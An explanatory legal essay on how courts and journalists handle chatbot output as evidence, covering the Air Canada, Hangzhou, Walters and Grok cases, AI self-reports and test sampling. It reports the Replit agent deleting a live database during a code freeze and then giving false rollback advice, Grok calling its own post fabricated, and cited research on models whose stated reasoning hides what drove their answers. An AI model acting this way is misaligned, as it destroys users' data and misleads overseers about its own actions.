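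A more serious problem is that many of the exceptions depend on human motives. For instance, courts admit some statements against the speaker's interest because people rarely invent facts that could cost them money or send them to prison. A chatbot has no money or liberty to lose. The exception for routine business records depends on the information having come from someone who knew the facts, which is not true of a chatbot's guess.

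The residual exception in Rule 807 is more promising. It admits hearsay that has "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness" and is more probative than any other evidence the party could reasonably obtain. The answer about Reed would fail the second condition, because the prosecutor can easily get the shift records and an accountant to analyse them. The best practical argument for Bellin's plan is that the judge would reach the same result as under the redraft without having to hear about training data or validation studies.

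In harder cases the judge would still have to decide whether the AI was trustworthy, and Rule 807 has no specific guidance on how to assess a model. The factors in the note to draft Rule 707 would help judges do this under Bellin's plan, even if the committee abandons the rule.

The plan would also have to define AI, and would face the same complaints of overbreadth. Pace University's law school blog warns that treating AI statements as hearsay could restrict tools that businesses and police use every day. Bellin replies that the hearsay exceptions would let in the AI evidence that courts ought to admit. The tenant in the heater example, for instance, would not need an exception if she offered the chatbot's answer only to show what the manufacturer told her.

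### Proposals in New York and Ontario

According to Bellin, US states have not agreed on how to fill the gap. A New York bill, A08110, would require independent support for evidence in which AI generates new information or reaches conclusions. Law360's *NY Bill Proposes New Admissibility Rules For AI Evidence* reports that this support would itself have to be admissible and bear some resemblance to the AI evidence. The bill would not cover AI that only makes analyzing existing evidence more efficient.

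If a similar rule applied at Reed's trial, the prosecutor might need other evidence, such as video of Reed taking cash. The requirement would protect a defendant when the chatbot's answer is the only evidence. But a prosecutor with a video has little use for ChatGPT's answer. Admitting it could make the case look stronger than it is, because jurors may count the video and the answer as two independent reasons to convict.

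Ontario's proposed rules for civil cases address the prompt more directly. A court could require a party that offers AI evidence to identify the system, its training data and the prompts, and to support the output's validity and reliability (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). The court would presume the evidence inadmissible if the party concealed that AI produced it. The drafting committee has sent the rules to the province's attorney general, and its chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, expected a revised text in November 2026.

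A prompt can distort an answer. In Lauwers's example, asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues will produce a materially different result from asking it to compare the worker's lack of productivity. He accepts that prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the rule would not give the other side an automatic right to see them. But if a party keeps its prompts secret, the judge may refuse to admit the answer. This is a sensible compromise for prompts that lawyers write. The bank manager typed her prompts before any lawyer was involved, so a party relying on her evidence would have little reason to withhold them.

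## Holding a company to what its chatbot told people

A customer who sues over a chatbot's wrong advice, like the tenant in the heater example, offers the advice as evidence only of what the company told them. The parties dispute whether the chatbot's words count as the company's own and whether the customer could reasonably rely on them.

### A bereavement fare from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Its support chatbot told Moffatt that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which allowed no discount after the trip. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first booking, but the airline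 refused a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money.

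Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, though the airline had not used those words, and he called it "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct rule did not help Air Canada, because the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its site against another.

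Moffatt's evidence of the conversation was a screenshot of part of the chatbot's reply. The decision doesn't quote Moffatt's question and describes it only as being about bereavement fares. Such an incomplete record would be a serious problem in many disputes, but here nobody contested the chatbot's words, and an Air Canada representative had already conceded by email that they were "misleading".

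The airline defended itself poorly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms that it never filed. Small-claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts. A company that displayed a clear warning beside the chat window might do better.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan in Hangzhou

A Chinese user surnamed Liang tried to hold a developer to its chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, report that he asked the general-purpose chatbot app about applying to a university in June 2025, and it gave him false information about a campus. When Liang corrected and criticised it, the app generated further replies affirming that the campus existed and making the offer. After he pasted in details from the university's official website, the app's next reply acknowledged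 the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court held that the developer had made no promise. Under Chinese law an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a binding promise of its own or act as the developer's agent, representative or messenger. The developer had not used the model as a tool for conveying a promise, and no evidence showed that it had agreed to be bound by the model's output. The court also thought that Liang had no good reason, given ordinary social expectations and business practice, to rely on a randomly generated offer.

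Liang's separate claim that the false information had harmed him also failed. The court required proof of fault and found none, because the developer had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. The developer had also used common techniques for improving accuracy, such as having the model look up documents before answering. Liang had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or lost anything else.

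Neither side appealed. The court had not published the full judgment when CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) appeared in February, so accounts of its reasoning are based on the court's announcement and press reports.

### A company's service desk and a general chatbot

Air Canada's chatbot and the Hangzhou chatbot both generated false statements about what their own company would do for the user. The cases differ mainly in what each company offered its chatbot for. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, and an airline might plausibly offer a refund within 90 days. The Hangzhou developer had released a general tool for writing and looking things up, and few people would expect such a tool's output to commit the developer to a large payment.

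The prompts also differed. Moffatt asked an ordinary question about fares. Liang received his offer during an argument, after telling the chatbot it was wrong, and a model may well generate a conciliatory offer at that point. He already doubted the information that the offer was supposed to guarantee.

China's consumer association has since made a similar distinction. Gao (2026), in *中消协发布消费提示*, reports its advice that a general chatbot does not represent any particular business, while a chatbot that a business uses for customer service is part of that business's service. A business therefore cannot avoid responsibility for an important answer about prices or refunds just by saying that an algorithm generated it.

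Some businesses have tried to do that. People's Daily's *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？* (2026) describes a delivery rider surnamed Ma whose platform had fined him 50 yuan. The platform's AI service agreed to refund the fine, but a human employee then told him that the AI's replies were for reference only. If Ma sued, the platform would be in a worse position than the Hangzhou developer, because it had chosen the AI service to handle his complaint.

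The same report also describes a chatbot speaking for a customer. A man surnamed Li let a resale platform's AI sell his second-hand sound card, and it cut the price from 1,000 yuan to 400. Li closed the order when he noticed. A buyer could argue that Li had authorised the AI to bargain for him, and Li could reply that he never authorised that price.

The tasks a company gives its chatbot are useful evidence of whether users could reasonably believe they were dealing with the company. Liao Huaixue, a lawyer quoted in People's Daily Overseas Edition's *AI客服“转人工”难？* (2026), thinks this belief may be reasonable if the company places the AI at its official service desk, lets it look up information and confirm orders, and gives no clear warning.

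A Chinese national standard that took effect on 1 September 2026 addresses the risky cases. According to the same report, an AI service may explain the rules on refunds, prices or compensation and collect documents, but a person or a set procedure should give the final confirmation. The standard is voluntary, though courts may refer to it. In a dispute like Ma's, the customer could argue that a platform departed from recommended practice by letting its AI approve refunds alone, while a platform that followed the standard could argue that the customer should have waited for confirmation.

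### When the output is itself the wrong

A defamation plaintiff alleges that the company published a false and damaging factual claim about them to someone else. This does not depend on a promise, so a developer that is not bound by its chatbot's promises may still be liable for what the chatbot writes about other people.

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, says that several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely linked Walters to embezzlement.

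The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, largely because of what Riehl knew. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's finding that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses" and had received repeated warnings about mistakes. The lawsuit was also more recent than the model's training data. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court concluded that a reasonable user in his position would not have taken it as fact without checking, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025) notes that Riehl admitted he had not believed it.

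Walters would have lost even if Riehl had believed the chatbot. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes was negligent, but the court said that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

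Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, suits of this kind are pointless, since every major chatbot carries them. The Georgia ruling can be read more narrowly, because Riehl had more than a general warning to make him doubt the summary, including his own experience and the earlier failed attempts. A reader who saw only the final summary would have had less reason to doubt it.

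In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against Elon Musk's company xAI over a public post by its chatbot Grok, which has its own account on the social network X. The account had falsely stated that Campact, a German campaigning association, received government money, and the court forbade xAI to spread the claim through the account. Hogan Lovells' summary of the order, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, explains that Campact learned of the claim because anyone on X could read the exchange, and that the court took jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association.

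Campact had an easier task than Walters because it sought an injunction, and a German claimant seeking one against a false statement does not have to prove fault or financial loss. Grok's post was also public on X, so disbelief by any one user, including the person who prompted it, was much less important than in the Georgia case, where Riehl was the only reader whose reaction mattered.

Obeying such an order may be harder for a chatbot company than for a newspaper. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must ensure its AI no longer makes the false claim. Deleting the post is simple, but a model may repeat the claim when someone words a question differently. If Campact suspected a breach, it would have to record the new post and the prompt behind it.

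### Two suits against Google

Two American suits filed in 2025 allege facts that were missing in Walters. In one, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleged that Google's AI-written search summaries falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. A customer who searches for a contractor's name has not prompted the software to make an accusation, and a cancelled contract is good evidence that someone believed it. If Wolf River can prove this, Google will get little help from the fact that Riehl did not believe the claim about Walters or that Walters suffered no damage.

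The activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Google's AI models had generated false accusations against him, including of sexual assault. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had misused developer tools to induce the statements, had not identified his prompts and had not named anyone the answers misled. The record of the prompts is therefore central. If a neutral question such as "Who is Robby Starbuck?" repeatedly produced the accusations, Google's argument about misuse would be weak. If they appeared only after a request to invent a scandal, someone reading the whole exchange would probably understand that they were fiction.

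Before reaching those questions, an American court may have to decide whether the chatbot's words are the company's or someone else's. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026), which covers Wolf River's suit under the company's legal name, LTL LED, discusses Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. But the Act also counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a content provider. A company therefore has a hard time claiming the protection if its model composed a new accusation, and has a better argument if the model only reproduced a sentence from someone else's website.

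According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, guidance that China's Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026 makes fault the general test for harm caused by AI. A provider may be liable if it receives proper notice that AI output violates someone's personality rights, which include reputation, and does not act promptly. Users who deliberately prompt an AI to produce such output may also be liable.

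### Whether a chatbot can make a party admission

Moffatt also had to prove what the bereavement fare would have been, and said that an Air Canada agent had quoted about $380 each way by telephone. Rivers accepted the figure because the airline, which knew its own fares, offered no other. This time Moffatt was relying on the truth of what Air Canada had said. In a US federal court, the agent's words would normally count as a party admission under Rule 801, because the agent was an employee speaking about fares as part of the job.

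If the chatbot had quoted the $380 instead, the court would need to know whose statement it was. If an employee had written the reply in advance, it would be the employee's, and the analysis would be the same as for the telephone call. If the software had copied the figure from the airline's fare table, the table would be the airline's statement and the chatbot would only have delivered it. But if a language model had generated the figure, no person would have asserted it. Moffatt could use Rivers's reasoning to argue that everything on the website is the airline's statement, and the airline would reply that no employee had ever quoted $380.

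The next difficulty is authority, because Rule 801's provisions on authorised speakers, agents and employees were written for people. A US court could decide, as the Hangzhou court did under Chinese law, that software cannot be an agent. If it extended these categories to software, Moffatt would need evidence of what the airline had set the chatbot up to do, such as its system prompt and its access to fares and bookings. The chatbot's own claim to speak for Air Canada would not be enough, because under Rule 801 a statement cannot by itself establish the speaker's authority.

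The subject of the statement matters too. An airline's support chatbot is meant to answer questions about fares. If Air Canada's chatbot wrote that the airline's mechanics had neglected an aircraft, the airline could argue that it had never authorised the chatbot to discuss maintenance. A human agent's remark about maintenance could fall outside the rule for the same reason.

A company can also adopt a chatbot's statement afterwards. If an Air Canada employee with authority over fares had read a screenshot of the $380 quote and confirmed it, Moffatt could have relied on that confirmation. The representative's email about the "misleading" advice was also an admission, and it was much safer to offer as evidence than anything the chatbot wrote because a human employee had made it.

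One justification for the party-admission rule is that a party can hardly complain about being unable to cross-examine itself, and it is free to explain what it said. This partly fits a company's chatbot, since the company has the logs and the fare table. But courts admit a party's statements without checking that the speaker had first-hand knowledge. A telephone agent who quotes a fare probably read it from a screen, whereas a language model can state one just as confidently without any source for it.

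If a court decided that no person spoke, the hearsay rule might not apply. In that case, Moffatt would not need the party-admission rule but would still have to persuade the court that the chatbot's figure was reliable. The most sensible approach is probably to treat scripted and copied replies as the company's statements, and to require other evidence for factual claims that a model composed. Customers would lose little, because they can request the company's records in the lawsuit.

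### Laws against blaming the AI

Two US states have passed laws against a defence like the one Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act has been in force since May 2024. Under it, a business accused of breaking a law that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the act.

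California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, covers civil lawsuits more broadly. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

Neither law would clearly have changed the results in these cases. Rivers rejected Air Canada's argument without a statute. OpenAI won because Riehl did not believe what ChatGPT told him, the company had taken precautions, and Walters had suffered no damage, so it did not need to argue that ChatGPT had acted on its own. AB 316 would leave all three defences available.

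The laws also do not set rules for handling a chatbot's statement as evidence. A customer in California still has to show that the chatbot produced the words, and a company can still use earlier parts of the conversation to argue that the customer coaxed it into an absurd promise. Neither statute makes a chatbot a person or an employee under the rules on party admissions. If Air Canada's chatbot had quoted a $380 fare to a customer in Los Angeles, AB 316 would stop the airline from blaming the software for any harm, but the customer would still have to give the court a reason to believe the figure.

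## Treating a chatbot's account of itself as an admission

A self-report is what a chatbot writes about its own workings, past actions, training or maker. When a self-report describes a fault, it reads like an admission from someone who should know. Reporters, teachers and litigants have treated self-reports as admissions, often without asking whether the chatbot had any information about the event.

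### Grok's "apology"

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photos of women and children to make them appear undressed or in bikinis. A post then appeared on Grok's account expressing deep regret for an image of two young girls. It called the image "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues".

User Mag lists The Hill, Newsweek and The Guardian among the many outlets that quoted Grok as apologising. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* called Grok's post a "formal apology" and dated it 28 December, although the post reproduced in the article was from 1 January. xAI had been silent for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026).

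The post was a reply to a user who had told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Another user asked for a "defiant non-apology", according to *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reproduces Grok's reply, which dismissed the image as "just pixels" and suggested that anyone upset should "maybe log off". Anyone who treats the first reply as xAI's admission of fault would also have to treat the second as xAI's refusal to admit any.

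A reporter could check parts of the apology by looking for the image it described, since Grok posts its images publicly. The claim that xAI was reviewing the problem was about what people at the company were doing, and Grok's reply gave no source for it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes another Grok post as Grok's statement: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Techdirt cites a count by Wired on 6 January, which found Grok publishing at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes, so any fixes under way had made little difference by then.

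The company acted later. On 8 January it limited the image tools on X to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. These were company decisions, and outsiders could test them. Baldocchi notes in *Defective by Design* that after xAI announced restrictions, the Associated Press found that a free account in California could still produce such images.

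### How newsrooms quote a chatbot

Editors usually check a quotation by confirming that the speaker used those words. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that Benj Edwards, a reporter who covers AI, lost a job over quotes that an AI system had invented. The Grok quotes were genuine, so they would have passed that check. The mistake was to treat Grok as a speaker that knew about the events and had the authority to answer for xAI.

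Parker Molloy argues in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (The Present Age) that such headlines let the people who made the decisions escape blame. xAI had refused to engage when reporters asked for comment, which was news in itself. Techdirt reports that Reuters first ran a headline beginning "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images", then changed it and added reporting.

An accurate story could still have mentioned the apology, as long as it reported that a user had asked Grok to write one, that another user had gotten it to write the opposite, and that xAI had not commented. If the story had included the prompt, few readers would have mistaken the post for a statement from xAI.

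### Grok's explanations of its 2025 failures

xAI sometimes posts its own statements from Grok's account on X, so the account name doesn't show who wrote a post. In July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and in a later reply it described the name as "pure satire", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Later that month xAI used the same account to apologize "for the horrific behavior that many experienced". A reply directly below a user's question is probably machine-written, while a standalone announcement may come from an employee, and only xAI's records can settle a doubtful case.

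X briefly suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025. Al Bawaba's *Elon Musk Grok chatbot faces brief suspension drama on X* (2025) reports that Grok at first generated text dismissing reports of the suspension and dating the screenshots to July. After the account was restored, its replies attributed the suspension to comments accusing Israel and the United States of genocide, technical bugs, X's rules on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had flagged. *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* adds that a reply to an AFP reporter attributed it to a July update that had loosened Grok's filters. Another reply read, "Musk and xAI are censoring me."

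Musk called Grok's suspension from X "just a dumb error" and wrote that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in playing it down, and X gave no official explanation, so his account does not establish the cause. But he could have asked the staff who suspended the account. Grok can draw on posts from X, so its explanations may have repeated the guesses of the users who were questioning it.

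In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". The AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have modified its system prompt, and Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. The question invited a guess. Anyone who had read the news could have made the same one, and Grok's answer added no evidence.

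A chatbot's denials are no more reliable than its confessions. In Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts*, a reporter confronted Grok with one of its own posts. Grok replied that "the screenshot is fabricated", but the reporter had a screen recording of the original.

### The Replit agent's "confession"

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from plain-English instructions. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but on the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

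Lemkin included the accusation in his question to the agent, which began "So you deleted our entire database without permission" and went on to mention the freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent agreed and listed the violations in bullet points. Asked why, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Asked to rate the disaster, it gave a score of 95 out of 100. Lemkin already had reason to doubt the agent's accounts of itself, because a day earlier, after other problems, it had written an apology email at his request that he thought contained lies or half-truths.

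The agent's central claim, that it had deleted the data, was right. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" and called this "[u]nacceptable", according to Fortune (2025). An agent of this kind normally works with a running record of its commands and their results, so the text it used to generate its answer may well have included a record of the deletion. Lemkin or Replit could also check the claim against the database.

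There was no similar record of panic. People who make a serious mistake at work often write that they panicked, and a model trained on their writing can produce the same explanation even if nothing like panic occurred. Taking the word literally might lead an engineer to look for ways to keep the agent calm, whereas Masad's remedies were to separate test databases from live ones and to add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

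The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide stated that a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin recovered the data and later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account.

In a lawsuit, Masad's post would be much better evidence against Replit than the confession, because a chief executive wrote it about the company's own product. If Lemkin had believed the false advice about the rollback and abandoned the data, he could have offered it to show what advice he got from Replit's product, much as Moffatt did with the chatbot's advice about the bereavement fare.

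### Asking ChatGPT who wrote an essay

Lemkin questioned the agent in the session where it had done the work, but in May 2023 an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce put students' essays into ChatGPT to find out whether it had written them. Rolling Stone reported that the instructor told the class this by email and initially withheld credit for essays that ChatGPT had labeled as its own.

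ChatGPT could not check whether it had written the essay, because it could not search other users' conversations and the model kept no list of texts it had produced. It had only the essay and a question suggesting that it might be the author. When a Reddit user pasted in part of the instructor's own doctoral dissertation and asked the same question, ChatGPT replied that it could have written that too.

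The university later announced that nobody had failed or missed graduation because of the accusations. It had cleared several students, and one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course. That admission does not show that the method works, because a chatbot that says it wrote nearly every essay will be right about the few it did write. Suppose ChatGPT wrote 10 of a class's 30 essays, and it says it wrote 9 of those and 16 of the other 20. The instructor would accuse 25 students, 16 of them innocent.

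The instructor could have discovered this by first testing ChatGPT on essays written before its release. Drafts and a file's editing history would have been better evidence of who wrote the text.

### Self-reports in the lawsuits against xAI

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images of her that Grok had generated. According to the complaint, quoted in The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk's xAI*, she found an altered photo and wrote publicly to Grok that she did not consent. Grok replied that her images would not be used or altered without her explicit consent. Many more images followed, and the complaint calls the assurance "a lie".

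To prove a lie, St. Clair would need to show that someone knew the assurance was false. A model can generate a promise to stop without any employee reading it and without any change to the image filters. The exchange may still help her case, which includes claims for negligence and defective design, because it shows that the product's output assured a victim of protection the product did not provide. The court could consider it for that purpose without treating Grok as xAI's spokesperson.

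Her own message might also help show that xAI knew she objected, though a public post to a chatbot is weak proof that any employee saw it. Her reports to X are better evidence. The complaint states that X replied by email that it had found no violation.

An Associated Press account in the San Mateo Daily Journal attributes the promise to "the platform" rather than to Grok. A promise from X's moderation staff would be much easier to treat as the company's own than one from Grok.

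No reported ruling has yet addressed the promise. In January a federal judge in New York refused St. Clair a temporary restraining order and asked why the case should not move to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). X's terms of service require users to bring disputes in Texas, where xAI had sued St. Clair for breaching those terms. In July the judge declined to pause the transfer while she challenged it in a federal appeals court, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

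Lawyers in a second case were more cautious. Berger Montague filed its *Class Action Complaint* (2026) for an anonymous woman in South Carolina three weeks after Grok's "apology", yet the complaint alleges that xAI's response "was not to admit that it had made a mistake". For xAI's own words, it quotes employees' posts about Grok's "spicy mode" and the system prompts that xAI publishes. One of these prompts placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" on the model unless other instructions specified some.

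The complaint does quote one kind of message from Grok, a notice that image generation was "currently limited to paying subscribers", with a link to a payment page. This reads like fixed text that an employee wrote for every user. If so, it is more directly the company's statement than the apology is.

### What a model can know about itself

A model can describe its own past only from its training data and its current input. Training normally ends before a company releases the model, so the training data cannot include what the model did after release. Unless the current input contains a record of those actions, such as a log of commands, the model can only produce a plausible account of them.

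The prompt strongly influences which account a chatbot gives of itself. Axios describes the familiar reply in which a chatbot agrees that it made a mistake, often just before making another. A chatbot may give this reply to a false accusation as readily as to a true one.

Researchers have also tested whether models can describe how they reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the total, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which did not match the calculations they had observed.

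In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. A litigant who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

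Models can also misjudge how well they have done. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports a test in which Google's Gemini correctly identified, on average, fewer than one of 20 hand-drawn sketches, but afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right. The researchers still recommend asking a chatbot how confident it is, because low stated confidence is a good sign that the answer is untrustworthy.

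Other experiments have found some self-knowledge. For *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which it always chose the riskier of two options. The examples never described this as risk-taking, but when the researchers asked the model about its attitude to risk, it described itself as bold and risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code likewise reported that their code was insecure. These reports described general tendencies, and the researchers could check them because they had chosen which tendencies to train.

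Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' reports about their own current state. Lindsey identified the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, added that pattern to the model's calculations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. A report of an injected thought was therefore informative in this experiment, but the absence of a report was only weak evidence that nothing had been injected.

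These results are of little help in assessing the usual chatbot confession. The positive findings concern trained habits and activity during the current conversation, while Grok's users wanted to know why X's staff had suspended an account. Newer models may describe their own processing better than these 2025 ones, but introspection would not give a model information about a decision it has no record of.

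### Using a self-report as a lead

An investigator can still use a chatbot's self-report as a lead. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change, saying that "an employee pushed the change because they thought it would help". The company reversed it.

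Here the model could copy the instruction from its input, so its answer was more like a leaked document than a recollection. But models can also invent system prompts, so if xAI had denied the instruction, users would have needed other evidence. Getting the same wording in several new conversations, without suggesting it in the question, would have been a good start. Babuschkin's confirmation was better evidence than any number of repeated answers, and it is what a reporter should quote.

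The Replit confession was useful in the same limited way. Lemkin could check the action and database it named against the command log and the missing records. Once the log confirms the deletion, the confession adds little as evidence. If the two conflict, the log should normally take precedence, unless there is reason to think someone has altered it.

The wording of a question matters even when an investigator only wants a lead. A request such as "List every command you ran today that changed a database" gives an agent less to agree with than an accusation does. The investigator can also ask about a deletion that never happened. If the agent confesses to that too, its first confession is very weak evidence.

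## Testing a chatbot to show what the product does

Testing a chatbot usually reveals more about it than asking it to describe itself. The output can be useful even if it is false, but how the tester obtained it matters.

One well-recorded example proves that the product can produce a certain output. To prove that ordinary users often get that output, a tester needs to try many prompts that resemble theirs. It is easy to collect evidence that an output is possible and then argue as though it proved that the output is common.

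### Three bad answers in 1,000 prompts and in 10

Suppose a consumer regulator tests the heater manufacturer's support chatbot and counts as bad any answer that approves of leaving the heater on overnight. One analyst randomly picks 1,000 questions that customers have asked, enters each in a new conversation, and gets 3 bad answers. A second analyst writes 10 prompts that seem likely to produce bad answers and also gets 3.

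Both analysts showed that the chatbot can give dangerous advice, but only the first estimated how often customers get it. The estimate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%. If customers ask 50,000 questions a month, they get about 150 dangerous answers, though the true number could be from about 30 to 440. The second analyst's rate of 30% applies only to those 10 prompts. No statistical formula can turn it into a rate for customers, because the analyst picked the prompts for their likely effect.

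Both results could be correct for the same chatbot. Suppose 1% of real questions resemble the second analyst's prompts, and the chatbot answers 30% of these badly and none of the others. Its overall rate of bad answers is then 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. With several types of question, the overall rate is the sum of each type's share of real use multiplied by its rate of bad answers. A tester can measure the rate for one type by entering such prompts repeatedly, but needs evidence about real users to know how often they ask that type of question.

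Three recorded conversations may be enough if the regulator only wants the manufacturer to correct advice that could start a fire. To accuse the company of routinely misleading customers, the regulator would need a random sample to estimate the overall rate of bad answers. Choosing the prompts also makes it possible to find rare dangers with fewer questions. If 0.3% of answers were bad, a random test of 100 questions would find no bad answers about 74% of the time.

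### The New York Times's 100 examples

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. Exhibit J to the complaint contained 100 examples of GPT-4 generating several paragraphs of the newspaper's text, according to Packet Storm's *OpenAI Accuses NYT Of Hacking ChatGPT To Set Up Copyright Suit*. In February 2024 OpenAI responded that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. OpenAI objected to the prompting, claiming that the "highly anomalous" results had taken tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and required the tester to enter parts of the articles, according to Newser's *OpenAI claims NYT paid someone to hack it*. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking laws.

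The Times replied that it had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times replies to OpenAI's motion to dismiss in testy exchange* (2024). In both accounts, the tester supplied part of the article. But an article's opening does not determine the paragraphs that follow, so a model that continues it nearly word for word, without searching the web, has almost certainly memorised the text. A few such continuations are good evidence of memorisation even if thousands of other attempts failed.

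OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is no substitute for a subscription because, in the ordinary course, nobody can use it to "serve up Times articles at will". The failed attempts matter more to this argument. When US courts decide whether copying was fair use, they consider its effect on the market for the original, which depends partly on what readers ask for and receive. Exhibit J is weak evidence of this. If the 100 examples came from 20,000 attempts, the success rate was 0.5%, and even that rate would apply only to people who prompt the model as the tester did. A reader stopped by a paywall might paste the few free lines into ChatGPT to get the rest, but the exhibit is no evidence that anyone did.

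The parties were still arguing about the exhibit two years later. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind it and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

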